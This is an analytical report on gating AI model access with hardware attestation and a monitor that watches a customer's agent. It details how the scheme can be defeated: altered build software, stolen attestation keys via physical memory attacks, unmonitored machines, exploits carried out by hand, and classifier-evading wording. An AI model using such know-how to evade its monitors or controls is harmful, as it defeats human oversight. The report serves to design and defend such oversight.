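Hess and colleagues describe how an insider might exploit this. At the time they examined Meta's system, someone compiled the startup software by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. An engineer could have replaced that software with a version that checked only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash. The altered version would have behaved normally in ordinary tests, and its measurement could have entered the approved list along with a legitimate update.

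The engineer could then have searched for a malicious file whose hash began with the same four bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search, but it can't feasibly find a full 32-byte match. Every later attestation would have been valid because the approved list contained the altered software.

A model provider faces the same risk from a bribed employee or a compromised supplier. It faces a further risk if it approves images that customers build themselves, perhaps because the security firm wants to add its own tools.

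Reproducible builds address the problem by letting anyone compile the source code and get an identical binary. The developers have to specify the exact versions of the compiler, libraries and build scripts, and remove anything that varies from one build to the next. The provider and the firm could then compile the image separately and compare measurements. Both could still miss a flaw in the source code, or use the same compromised compiler.

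Where this is too difficult, a trusted builder can compile the code and sign a statement that links the binary to its source. Gloria Z gives GitHub Actions as an example, and names Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) as a framework for build security. Anyone who controls the builder can still sign a false statement.

NVIDIA expects the parties to gated weights will usually agree on signed software and measured builds without reading all of each other's source code. It suggests they may also need source review, an outside audit or evidence of a reproducible build for sensitive data.

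In response to the audit, Meta automated its builds and kept stricter records of the components in each image. But outsiders still could not reproduce the full images, so Hess and colleagues marked the issue as partly resolved. In April 2026, Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as challenging.

Meta also records each release in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to software that is not in the log. This makes it hard to secretly give one user a special version, but a logged version could still be harmful. Meta also acknowledges that the log lacks the cryptographic structure that some transparency logs use, so users have to trust Cloudflare as well. A model provider could use a similar log to show customers that they all received the same monitor.

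None of these methods works well for a monitor's classifier. A reviewer can read the code that runs the classifier but cannot tell from its millions or billions of numerical weights which attacks it will miss, so the provider has to find that out by testing.

### Whether the monitor works

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved monitor has a bug, every machine that passes attestation has the same bug. NVIDIA likewise says its design does not protect against vulnerable code inside the protected machine.

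The security firm's monitor would be unusually exposed to attack, because the agent it watches routinely connects to systems that may be hostile. Data from those systems arrives through permitted connections. If the monitor has a fault in how it reads that data, an outsider could use the fault to disable it without touching the hardware.

According to Trail of Bits, negative testing would have found many of the faults in Meta's system. This kind of testing checks what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input. To test a monitor, the provider might stop its process, fill its disk or send it malformed records, and confirm that the agent stops each time. Such tests reduce the number of bugs but cannot show that none remain.

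A monitor without bugs can still misclassify content. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed nearly half of the unsafe items in its test. A customer can also look for content that a classifier wrongly accepts. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer gets false advice past the guardrail and then publishes it with a valid proof attached.

One recommendation is that verifiers accept only guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, based on shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. A model provider can follow this advice more easily than an ordinary user, because it can attack its own monitor and withdraw a version that fails. However, a score on a fixed test usually overstates how well the monitor does against someone who can keep trying new inputs.

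The monitor also has to withstand tampering by the unmeasured agent beside it. AMD's privilege levels can separate the two more strongly than a sandbox under a shared kernel. If the monitor ran at the highest level, as Mao and Chang's measuring program does, an agent that took over the operating system still could not edit the monitor's memory.

A monitor placed further from the agent would have less context. To determine why a program had started, it would need information from the operating system, which could be false if the system were compromised. Mao and Chang's program avoids this problem because it only checks hashes and does not have to determine what an agent is trying to do.

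### What happens on other machines

The firm can pass attestation with one machine and run a second without a monitor. If the credential is properly bound and nobody relays the connection, the second machine cannot call the provider's model. It can still run another company's model, or an open model the firm has downloaded.

A valid report from one confidential virtual machine does not show whether the firm runs unmonitored agents outside it. Each machine has its own encryption key, and its report contains only its own measurement. The isolation that makes the report trustworthy, by preventing neighbouring machines from looking into the monitored one, also prevents the monitor from looking into them. The report would be equally valid whether the firm ran nothing else or had 50 unmonitored agents on the same server.

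Gloria Z considers the same gap in the setting of an international treaty on AI. An operator might conceal 1 per cent of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second. At 10^17 operations a second, the hidden work would reach 10^24 operations, a strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

Inspectors could look for hidden work by comparing the attested workloads with the building's power use and network traffic. A provider that shipped gated weights to a dedicated set of machines could make a similar comparison. This would not reveal hidden work by the security firm, which can buy another computer or rent one from a different cloud company.

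#### Carrying outputs out

The firm can also misuse the provider's own model while running it only on the attested machine. Suppose the agent writes a working exploit during an authorised test, and an employee copies it from the test report to a laptop and uses it against a company that never agreed to a test. Every action on the attested machine was legitimate, so the monitor had nothing to block.

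*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a system for parties that distrust each other. The parties declare every output channel in advance, and the system prevents a program from opening any other. But it does not limit the meaning of what passes through a permitted channel.

The firm needs at least one such channel, because its clients pay for the findings. The provider could let descriptions of a weakness leave the machine and block working exploits, but a skilled employee might rebuild the exploit from the description. The provider could instead have someone review each report before release, but this would delay the firm's work and expose its clients' weaknesses to the reviewer.

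The monitoring still constrains some attacks. Breaking into a network usually takes many steps, each depending on how the target responded to the last. An employee working from the laptop would have to bring each response back to the attested machine to get the model's next suggestion, and the monitor could detect data from a system outside the client's list. The employee could remove identifying details first, but the work would be much slower than letting the agent run alone. Attested monitoring is therefore more useful against misuse that needs the model continuously than against misuse that needs only one good output.

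### An illustrative calculation

A simple product combines the coverage of the scheme with the quality of the monitor. Let c be the share of misuse that passes through the attested environment, and d the share of that misuse that the monitor catches. Then:

share caught = c × d

As an illustration, take c = 0.8, an assumed figure, and d = 0.54, the recall of Llama Guard 3 on unsafe conversation:

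0.8 × 0.54 = 0.432

Of 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch 432 and miss 368, and the other 200 would take place elsewhere. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured c, since the scheme does not yet exist, and d comes from a test on conversation, not cyberattacks. The formula is more useful for comparing improvements than for forecasting.

| Case | c | d | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
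| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.54 | 43% |
| Much better monitor | 0.8 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Perfect monitor | 0.8 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Complete coverage, same monitor | 1.0 | 0.54 | 54% |
| Much better monitor, but most misuse moves elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.95 | 19% |

From the starting values, improving the monitor by raising d by 0.1 adds 8 percentage points to the share caught, while widening coverage by raising c by 0.1 adds 5.4. But the share caught can never exceed c, however good the monitor is.

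The last case matters because customers choose which machine to use. A careless employee may misuse the model on whatever machine is at hand, so c could be high for accidents and impulsive misuse. Someone planning a crime knows which machine has the monitor and will avoid it where possible. A stricter monitor could lower c by giving that person more reason to use a different machine.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes the monitor has only one chance to catch an attack. If an attack took three steps on the attested machine and the monitor had an independent 54 per cent chance of catching each, it would catch at least one step with probability 1 − 0.46³, or about 90 per cent. With c = 0.8, the share of attacks caught would rise to about 72 per cent. But the chances are probably not independent, because a customer who finds wording that the classifier accepts can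 use it for all three steps. The share caught then falls back towards 43 per cent.

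## When the customer controls the hardware

Chip makers designed confidential virtual machines to withstand a host that runs a hostile hypervisor, but not one that takes the server apart. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead state that AMD's design relies on whoever hosts the machine not to attack the silicon. This is a fair assumption for a cloud company, because its business depends on tenants' trust.

Attestation relies on the assumption that whoever holds the server won't tamper with the chip that produces the proof. That assumption is much weaker in attestation-gated access, where the server may belong to the customer the provider wants to check. A security firm that owns its server, for example, can work on the machine in private for months, and if it forged an attestation, it could use the model without the monitor.

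### Three places for the machine

| Where the machine is | Who can open it | What might deter them |
|---|---|---|
| An independent cloud company's data centre | The cloud company's staff | Guards, cameras and the company's reputation |
| The customer's own building | The customer's staff | The contract and the risk of discovery |
| A state's facility | The state's agencies | Very little |

Attestation is strongest when a neutral cloud company hosts the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes running software audits inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), notes that in theory the guarantees hold no matter who hosts the machine. It still recommends a neutral host, because a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access. Cloud data centres are suitable because access is tightly controlled and their locations are often secret. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn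 and colleagues, 2025) adds that a cloud company caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain.

The argument fails if the cloud company is itself the customer, and it does not rule out a bribed technician. If the security firm rents a whole physical server instead of a virtual machine, it can also install its own hypervisor and control the host's software, although it still cannot touch the hardware.

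In the second case, the firm or its client keeps the machine on its own premises. Customers would most want gated weights in this setting, but the provider could also lose the most, because a forged report would release the key that decrypts the weights.

A state can examine machines in a laboratory before installing them, and it may have influence over the chip maker. In *Part II* of their study of hardware guarantees for AI, Petrie and Aarne (April 2025) judge that software backed by TEEs is probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. They think it may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the checks. By the end of 2025, however, researchers had shown that the checks could be broken without a major effort.

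### What researchers had established by 2026

Three results published in autumn 2025 concern the memory encryption on which TEEs depend.

- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that Intel's memory encryption does not keep SGX attestation keys secret from someone with direct access to the hardware (Intel).
- Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, showed that limited physical access to a server's motherboard is enough to defeat the protection of data in memory (KU Leuven).
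- TEE.fail, which extends WireTap, showed that newer servers with DDR5 memory do not keep encrypted data confidential from an attacker with physical access either (Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)).

Cost is little protection. The equipment for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros and that for TEE.fail less than $1,000.

According to *TEE Anchor*, the weakness lies in the processor's built-in encryption engine, so a full repair needs new hardware. An earlier consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because the protection slowed it down. A repair is therefore technically possible, but waiting for one is unrealistic as of 2026, according to the paper.

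Other attacks need no physical access. A side channel is an indirect leak, for example through timing or power use, from which other software can work out a secret. Gloria Z lists several that have exposed protected memory or keys, and notes that chip makers can patch many of them, though some fixes reduce performance. A customer who controls the hypervisor is well placed to exploit those that remain unpatched.

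*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a more serious attack, which used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title suggests, someone who holds that secret can make old firmware pass as patched, so a firmware update would not restore trust in that chip.

#### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD accept the physical findings but say their products do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel cites its 2021 publication on the limits of its memory encryption and does not plan to issue a vulnerability record for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside what its products promise to prevent. A provider that withdrew approval only when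 a new vulnerability record appeared could miss these attacks.

Manufacturers offer partial defences. AMD's firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup and includes the result in the attestation report, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* mentions a later attack that evaded this sort of check. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it also lists both generations as affected by TEE.fail. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its GPUs' confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

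Intel also advises anyone who relies on a platform to find out how well its owner protects it physically. A model provider therefore needs both a valid signature and some knowledge of where the machine is.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attacker who can read the memory of one confidential virtual machine gets the data on that machine for as long as the access lasts. In a gated service, most of this data already belongs to the customer, so a customer that attacks its own machine learns little.

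An attestation key is much more valuable. With it, the security firm could write and sign a report that met all six of the gate's conditions, even if the approved image had never run. The firm could use the model from a laptop and produce a new report at each renewal. The WireTap researchers say that a stolen key lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code in the open (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

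TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully up to date, so the gate's firmware check does not detect this attack. Reports forged with the keys would also look exactly like real ones.

According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where a physical attack can reach it. It does not include AMD's SEV-SNP in that group, but an attack on an AMD machine's memory could still expose the private key to which the gate binds its credential, which would make a relay possible. A firm using a relay would have to keep a genuine machine running to get new credentials, whereas a forger with an attestation key would not need one.

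A forger does leave one trace, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to a particular processor. Every report signed with a stolen key leads back to the same processor, so the provider could limit the number of credentials it issues to each one. If a server has room for 20 monitored virtual machines and the provider receives 600 requests from its processor, that is a sign of forgery. The limit would stop a customer from selling forged access on a large scale, but it would not stop a customer from running a single unmonitored agent.

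### The manufacturer's own keys

A customer has to steal an attestation key to forge a report, but the manufacturer can issue a new one. Whoever controls AMD's or Intel's root key can certify an attestation key for a chip that does not exist and then use it to sign reports for any software. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept and counts it among the problems with no settled solution.

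The risk is small for most commercial customers. A security firm has no obvious way to make AMD certify a false key, and AMD would put its whole server business at risk by agreeing. A government, however, may be able to compel a company under its jurisdiction or infiltrate it. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so combining their evidence does little to protect a provider if the customer is the United States government. A foreign state would worry that American agencies could use the same keys to deceive it. Gloria Z argues that the parties to an international treaty probably could not accept relying on manufacturers from only one country.

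One option is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip, so the manufacturer has no list of secret keys to leak. Someone still has to certify that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, and a dishonest certifier could vouch for a fake.

### Withdrawing trust from a chip generation

If a key leaks from one known chip, the verifier can blocklist that chip. The Milan result is harder to deal with, because the same attack may work on every processor of that generation and the provider cannot tell which ones an attacker has already compromised.

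Refusing the whole generation is technically simple, since the verifier only has to stop accepting its certificates, but it also shuts out honest customers. Suppose 1,000 machines use the gate and 250 have Milan processors. All 250 lose access, even if only one belongs to a customer who cheats. Customers who rent can ask their cloud company for a newer machine, perhaps at a higher price, while those who own their servers have to replace them.

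Replacing chips that lack a new hardware protection takes years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation of AI chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. They add one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The estimate is for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), but there is no obvious reason why server processors would be replaced much faster.

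The provider may also have no safer chips to switch to. WireTap and Battering RAM applied to Intel's third-generation Xeon platforms, and TEE.fail applies to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. A provider that refused every Intel generation with a published physical attack would exclude four consecutive generations. A more practical rule is to accept affected chips only where customers cannot physically access them. For AMD's Milan chips, the provider would also want to exclude customers who control the host's software.

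### Accepting only named cloud sites

A verifier applying such a rule needs evidence of who holds the machine. AMD's separate attestation key for cloud companies provides this for its own hardware. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, which work only with Intel's technologies, are certificates in which the owner vouches for a machine listed by its unique identifier. *TEE Anchor* extends the idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

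1. When a cloud company installs a server, it reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence that the manufacturer has certified.
2. The company signs a certificate containing that identifier and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks a machine's attestation report in the usual way. It then checks that the identifier behind the report matches a certificate from a company on the provider's list.
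4. When the company sells or scraps the server, it revokes the certificate.

The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware. The check blocks a key the security firm extracted from its own server, because no listed company has vouched for that server's processor.

The scheme cannot detect an attack on a listed machine. A supplier could extract the key before delivery, or a buyer could do so after resale if the cloud company forgot to revoke the certificate. *TEE Anchor* leaves physical security and purchasing to the cloud company. The scheme also does not help a customer that has to keep the machine on its own premises. Such a customer could issue certificates for its own servers, but these would only confirm that the customer has physical access to them.

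### Proof of location

Rezabek and colleagues add a check that uses a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Many servers contain one, and a cloud company can certify the TPMs in its own data centres. In a managed cloud, the customer's virtual machine obtains one signed statement from Intel's hardware and another from the cloud company's virtual TPM. Both contain measurements of the same startup. If the measurements disagree, the two statements came from different machines or someone has altered one of them.

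A customer who rents the whole server could replace the virtual TPM with a fake. To guard against this, Intel's hardware measures the host's software, and the physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if that software is unaltered. The virtual machine also puts a hash of the corresponding public key in its own report, which links that report to the check on the host. This system has been built on Google Cloud with Intel processors, but it does not yet work on AMD's, which have no runtime registers to compare.

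Their security proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. If the firm had already extracted a key from a server on its own premises, it might rent a genuine cloud machine, obtain a valid TPM statement there, and forge a processor report with matching measurements. Checking the processor's identifier against the cloud company's list, as *TEE Anchor* does, should expose the mismatch. Using both methods would therefore work better than using the TPM alone, though the TPM's statement would add a delay of several hundred milliseconds.

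The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, takes a third approach. According to *TEE Anchor*, it keeps a shared register that links processors to physical locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each new entry. This process is slow and expensive, but it suits parties who do not trust any single cloud company.

These methods help only if the location is well guarded, because even perfect proof that a server is in the customer's basement gives the provider no reason to trust the server.

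### Evidence from several manufacturers

Stealing one key may be enough to defeat a requirement for valid reports from both the CPU and the GPU, because the software in the virtual machine links the two reports, and only the CPU's report proves that this software is genuine. A firm that can forge the CPU's report can pair it with a real report from a GPU that it uses however it likes. TEE.fail describes a similar attack, which used extracted keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside the protected environment.

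A second manufacturer's chip adds more protection if it checks the work independently. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three small processors from different makers, giving them the same instructions and accepting the majority result. No current server does this, but it would prevent one corrupt manufacturer from approving a false result alone. They warn, however, that extra processors could also give a corrupt manufacturer a chance to sabotage the machine.

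### Sealed enclosures

If the machine has to stay with the customer, the only option left is to make it hard to open. Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators. An auditable "guarantee processor" would check the work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both the processor and the accelerator.

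A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. This may be enough to verify past behaviour, but it is often too late for controlling access, because the customer could open the enclosure the day after an inspection, steal the key and use it until the next one. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect a breach, then erases its secrets or permanently disables the accelerator. It needs a battery so that this works without mains power. Another design derives the signing key from physical properties of the enclosure, so that breaking in destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but it may react too slowly to some attacks unless designers add sensors.

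Heat and maintenance make such enclosures hard to build. Some AI chips give off 1,200 watts, and air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool them. Ideally nobody would open an enclosure after sealing it, but parts fail. If each accelerator had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, an assumed figure, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure among n accelerators would be:

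P = 1 − 0.98^n

The chance that at least one accelerator fails is 15 per cent for an enclosure of eight and 77 per cent for an enclosure of 72, the number in one of NVIDIA's current racks. Designers could include spares, but that would raise the price. Smaller enclosures fail less often but have to fit each model of chip more closely.

Manufacturers already sell sealed devices that protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four with the highest rating under the American standard FIPS 140. They know of no public break of any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

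Tampering with a large share of a data centre's machines would be hard to hide. This helps enforce a treaty that limits total computing power, because a cheat would need thousands of chips. The same reasoning does not apply to an access gate, because an attacker who opens a single machine can extract a key that signs reports for all the others. A protective enclosure would also have to cover more than the accelerator, because the 2025 attacks targeted the memory beside the server's main processor.

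### Open chip designs

Customers and providers currently have to trust what manufacturers say about how security hardware works. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for the small component that holds a device's keys and checks its firmware. Gloria Z reports that some open designs are used in commercial products, and expects hardware shared by parties that distrust each other to become more open, as encryption software did.

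Publishing a design lets independent experts look for flaws and deliberate backdoors before a chip goes into production, but they cannot tell from the design whether the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. This would make it riskier for a manufacturer to add a backdoor to many chips, but it could miss a few altered ones. The rest of the processor, including its memory encryption, would remain closed unless its maker published that part of the design too.

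Open chip designs also still require someone to put a secret key in each chip or certify the one it generates. A customer who opens the machine can reach its memory just as easily whether the chip's design is open or closed.

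## Customer privacy and control over the approved list

A monitor that covers more of an agent's work can also read more of the customer's business. The security firm's monitor would have access to the firm's attack tools, its clients' network plans and passwords, and every weakness the agent finds. If the firm removed a part of the monitor that read too much, or repaired a part that kept crashing, the monitor's image would have a different measurement and fail the gate's access rule.

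### The trusted computing dispute

People have argued about such requirements for more than twenty years. In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel and other companies promoted "trusted computing", a group of hardware features that included remote attestation for personal computers. A music shop could use attestation to refuse to send a song to any player that allowed copying.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, called this "treacherous computing" because the hardware would enforce other people's rules against the machine's owner. His essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, published by the GNU Project, warns that studying and accepting the terms is not enough, because once users depend on a program, its maker "can change the deal".

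The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2004), a digital-rights group, argued in comments to the industry body that wrote the specifications that attestation shifts power away from owners, with no limit in principle on what a company's policy might require. Before attestation, an owner could run a program under a debugger or on a simulated computer, and the program was not supposed to be able to detect this. Owners used this freedom to avoid being locked in to one supplier. Attestation removes it because a remote company can demand proof that the program is running on a real, unmodified machine.

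For the security firm, the objection is strongest some time after it signs up. Suppose the firm builds its business around the model, and a year later the provider adds a rule to the monitor that reports which rival models the firm uses. The firm is still free to change the software on its machine, but it would lose access to the model if it did. *Web Environment Integrity API* (Cox, 2023) criticises a Google proposal, later abandoned, to let websites check visitors' browsers. It argues that the freedom to change a program means little if the changed program no longer works, and describes the same effect on Android phones, where Google's attestation services already restrict users, most commonly in Google Pay and banking apps.

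The usual reply is that a provider can set conditions on access to its model. The provider owns the model, could be partly responsible for harm done with it, and already forbids misuse by contract. Attestation only lets the provider check compliance. Even EFF's white paper on trusted computing, as quoted in Boing Boing's *EFF's Trusted Computing white-paper* (2003), recognised that attestation lets people avoid sending sensitive data to a compromised system. A customer that dislikes the condition can decline it and keep its computers as they are.

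This reply works well for a single virtual machine that the firm rents just for this, since the firm's other computers stay under its control. It works less well if every leading provider imposes the same condition, because a firm that declined would then have to leave the industry. It also justifies only conditions that reduce misuse of the model. A rule requiring reports on the use of rival models might help catch an attack split between several models, but those reports would also be valuable commercial information.

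Critics of trusted computing proposed owner override, which would let owners make their machines attest to any software they chose. An access gate could not allow this, because a customer could then switch off the monitor and still attest that it was running. The customer's protection has to come instead from limits on the monitor and on the provider.

### What the customer can check first

The security firm can examine the monitor before trusting it with a client's data. If the provider publishes the source code and supports reproducible builds, the firm can confirm that the approved image was built from the code it read. The firm can also launch a copy with debugging on, give it invented client data, and inspect every message the copy tries to send. The debug copy would fail the gate's check, but on AMD hardware it has the same measurement as the live one, so the firm would know it had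 tested the right software.

Testing could still miss a function that activates only on a particular date or command. A stronger protection is to send every report through a small output program that accepts only a fixed format, such as a time, a rule number and a count. One 64-byte report every ten minutes would add up to about nine kilobytes a day, which is too little to copy the firm's source code but enough for many passwords. The output program therefore has to restrict the contents of reports as well as their size.

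Attestation can also protect the customer's data after it leaves the customer's machine. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system in which users' devices can verify what code a server will run on their data. The system runs only the code that needs protection inside the TEE, notably the code that handles data before anonymisation, so that outsiders have less to examine. A model provider could process the monitor's reports in the same way, and the customer's machine would send them only after checking the server's attestation.

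If the provider keeps the monitor's source code secret, the customer may still be able to learn something about it. *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (2021) describes a program inside a TEE that checks secret source code for an agreed property and ties the result to the finished executable. The customer learns whether the code has the property without seeing any of the code. The property could be that the monitor writes to the network only through the output program. However, the analysis can also return "unknown", which is likely for a large program.

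### Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring

A fixed format limits how much information leaves the machine, but the customer may also want some control over what the provider looks for. An AI classifier that reads conversations looks for whatever its written description specifies, so the same software can search for bioweapon synthesis or for political opinions. The customer normally cannot see this description.

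*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a protocol to address this problem for customers with zero data retention. *Auditor in a box*, a longer account by one of the protocol's authors, gives the steps.

1. The customer and the provider agree on a plan and both sign it. The plan lists the permitted kinds of question, the code and prompts to run, the model to use and the format of the answers.
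2. The TEE creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes the public key with its attestation. It seals the private key to that chip and that exact software.
3. The provider encrypts each conversation log with the public key and stores only the encrypted version, which it cannot read.
4. When the provider wants to check something, it sends the TEE the signed plan, the encrypted logs and its question.
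5. The TEE compares the question with the plan. If the question is out of scope, the TEE rejects it and never runs it on the logs.
6. If the question is in scope, an open-source language model answers it from the decrypted logs.
7. An output filter removes anything the plan does not allow and releases the rest.

Neither side can change the plan alone, because the TEE requires a new signature from each. The provider in the earlier example could not start asking about rival models until the firm agreed.

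#### The demonstration

A working version of the protocol runs on a confidential virtual machine from Tinfoil. In the example, a user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and a fictional AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The output filter scans for personal details and withholds any group with fewer than three members, so the company receives only totals.

This shows that the steps work together on real hardware, but it is not yet evidence that the system is secure. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, that a restart may erase the plans, and that no determined opponent has tested it. It offers a tool for comparing the error rates of different prompts but reports no accuracy figures for the monitoring itself.

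#### Where the guarantee is weaker

In the published example plan, an input filter checks the provider's question against the monitoring policy. If the filter is a language model, a carefully worded question about a forbidden subject might pass. The limit on answers is harder to evade because ordinary code can enforce it. A plan might allow only yes or no, which is one bit of information per run.

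Small answers add up, though. A random password of 20 characters, each chosen from 95 possibilities, contains this much information:

20 × log₂(95) ≈ 131.4 bits

If the scope check failed, 132 yes-or-no questions could reveal the password. At one question every ten minutes, that would take 22 hours. The plan should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

The customer also has to trust the provider to encrypt the logs and keep no other copy, because a provider that runs the model normally handles the conversation in readable form before encrypting it. Attestation-gated access could improve on this for the agent's actions, because the approved monitor could encrypt its log of commands and connections before the log left the customer's machine. The provider would then never hold a readable record of them.

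Updating the software could also make old logs unreadable, because the private key is sealed to one version. The design would need a safe way to pass the key to the new version. The logs could also be lost if the chip failed.

#### Appeals

The classifier will sometimes flag innocent work. *Auditor in a box* lets the customer respond inside the TEE. The customer can correct an error in the data that caused the flag, or propose a second question whose answer would explain the flag. For example, the security firm might ask the TEE to confirm that the client had signed a permission for the system in question. A public ledger records both failed and successful appeals, so a customer cannot keep appealing unnoticed until one succeeds.

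The post is too optimistic in claiming that this process can resolve "basically any dispute". It argues that a wrongly accused party always has evidence that clears it, but the evidence may belong to a client who will not release it, or the client may have given permission by telephone. The post also suggests making the classifier more sensitive because appeals are available. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 1,000 actions a day, the firm would have to prepare ten appeals every day.

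### Checking the process instead of the content

Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring is one case of a broader argument. Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in June 2026, objects to the idea that people must give up privacy as a "freedom tax" for AI safety. She argues that an overseer can check how a system handles data instead of reading the data. Every request would have to pass through safety filters, access controls and logging, and the hardware would attest that the software doing this was running. A second private system could decide what to do about flagged material, under its own attested rules. Companies already build much of this technology to sell private AI services, so overseers could reuse it.

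The argument depends on several premises, and some are weaker than others.

The measured software has to be the software that runs. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) tested Venice, a commercial AI service that encrypts prompts to a key in an Intel attestation, and verified the chain as far as its second machine. But the gateway, which decrypts the prompts, used a development image and built its code at startup using a stored cache. The measurement therefore did not identify one exact program, and a user with a valid attestation could still be unsure what code had read the prompt.

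The commercial technology also has to be available where overseers need it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for using AI models, do not offer attested model processing through their APIs. It predicts that companies could adapt existing infrastructure if a regulator required it within two to three years. The missing API support matters less for a gated service, which mainly needs a confidential virtual machine on the customer's side.

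The overseer must know that no relevant work happens elsewhere, which Gloria Z herself calls "the gaping hole in this plan". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, adds disconnection from outside networks, physical monitoring, accounting for computing resources, and repeating computations on different kinds of hardware. A security firm could not accept most of this because its agent has to connect to clients' networks.

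Finally, if the second private system cut the firm off by mistake, a person would need to read the flagged commands to correct the error. The argument therefore makes a good case against routinely reading customers' work, but someone would still occasionally need to read it to investigate a problem.

#### The political objection

Several readers of a copy of Gloria Z's article rejected the whole approach. One argued that governments that want surveillance will take over any system built for "privacy-preserving" monitoring, because such monitoring differs little from surveillance. Another, after decades of watching TEEs enforce copy protection, wanted to "kill it with fire". A third reader's comment lends some support to their fear. This reader imagined all new advanced GPUs running only approved software, as iPhones do with apps, and suggested that AI safety would be easier if a central authority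 already controlled what servers could run.

Requiring both the provider and the customer to sign a monitoring plan gives some protection against a provider that wants to widen its monitoring, but little against a government that can order both to sign. The customer could still find out that the scope had changed, because its own signature would be on the new plan. It would learn less if the provider changed a secret classifier on the provider's own servers.

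### Who controls the approved list

Remote attestation spread slowly, partly because somebody has to maintain the list of acceptable software. The security blogger mjg59 explains that computers vary too much for anyone to say what a legitimate set of measurements is outside tightly controlled settings. Companies therefore mostly used attestation on their own machines. An access gate avoids some of this variation by supplying the image, but the list still grows quickly. Three monitors, two makes of processor, three cloud companies and four recent kernels would give 72 combinations to build and test.

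#### Who approves a monitor

The provider knows the most about how people misuse its model, and it is partly to blame if the monitor fails. But it also has reasons to favour its own product and to collect more data than it needs. An independent body could approve monitors by testing them against published attacks and privacy limits. *Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* suggests that regulators might keep a list of approved analysis tools and use attestation to confirm that a company had used one. But a single official list would be slower to change and would give the government the kind of control that Gloria Z's critics fear.

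A workable compromise would be to let several accredited testers approve monitors, while the provider could suspend any monitor immediately but would have to give its reasons. The provider could still refuse to do business with the customer, so this arrangement would need the support of a contract or the law.

#### Urgent fixes

Suppose researchers publish a serious flaw in the image's kernel. The firm can install the patch immediately, but the patched image can't access the model until the provider adds its measurement to the approved list. If approval takes three days, the firm must either stop work or keep connecting a vulnerable machine to hostile systems until then.

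The provider can shorten the delay by preparing new images as soon as it hears of a flaw. It should normally approve the new version first, accept both for a short time, and then withdraw the old one. If attackers are already using a flaw to disable the monitor, the provider may have to withdraw the old version before a replacement exists.

Making repairs quickly conflicts with the customer's right to inspect each change. If both the provider and the customer had to sign every repair, a slow customer could delay a security fix. But if only the provider had to sign, it could widen its monitoring and call the change a fix. One solution is to set separate rules for security fixes and for changes that widen monitoring.

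| Change | Who would approve it |
|---|---|
| A repair that leaves the output program and the plan as they were | The provider, with the code published for later inspection |
| A new rule that blocks some actions | The provider, with notice except in an emergency |
| A new field in the reports or a new kind of question | Both parties |
| A new client's list of authorised systems | The firm, within the provider's upper limit |

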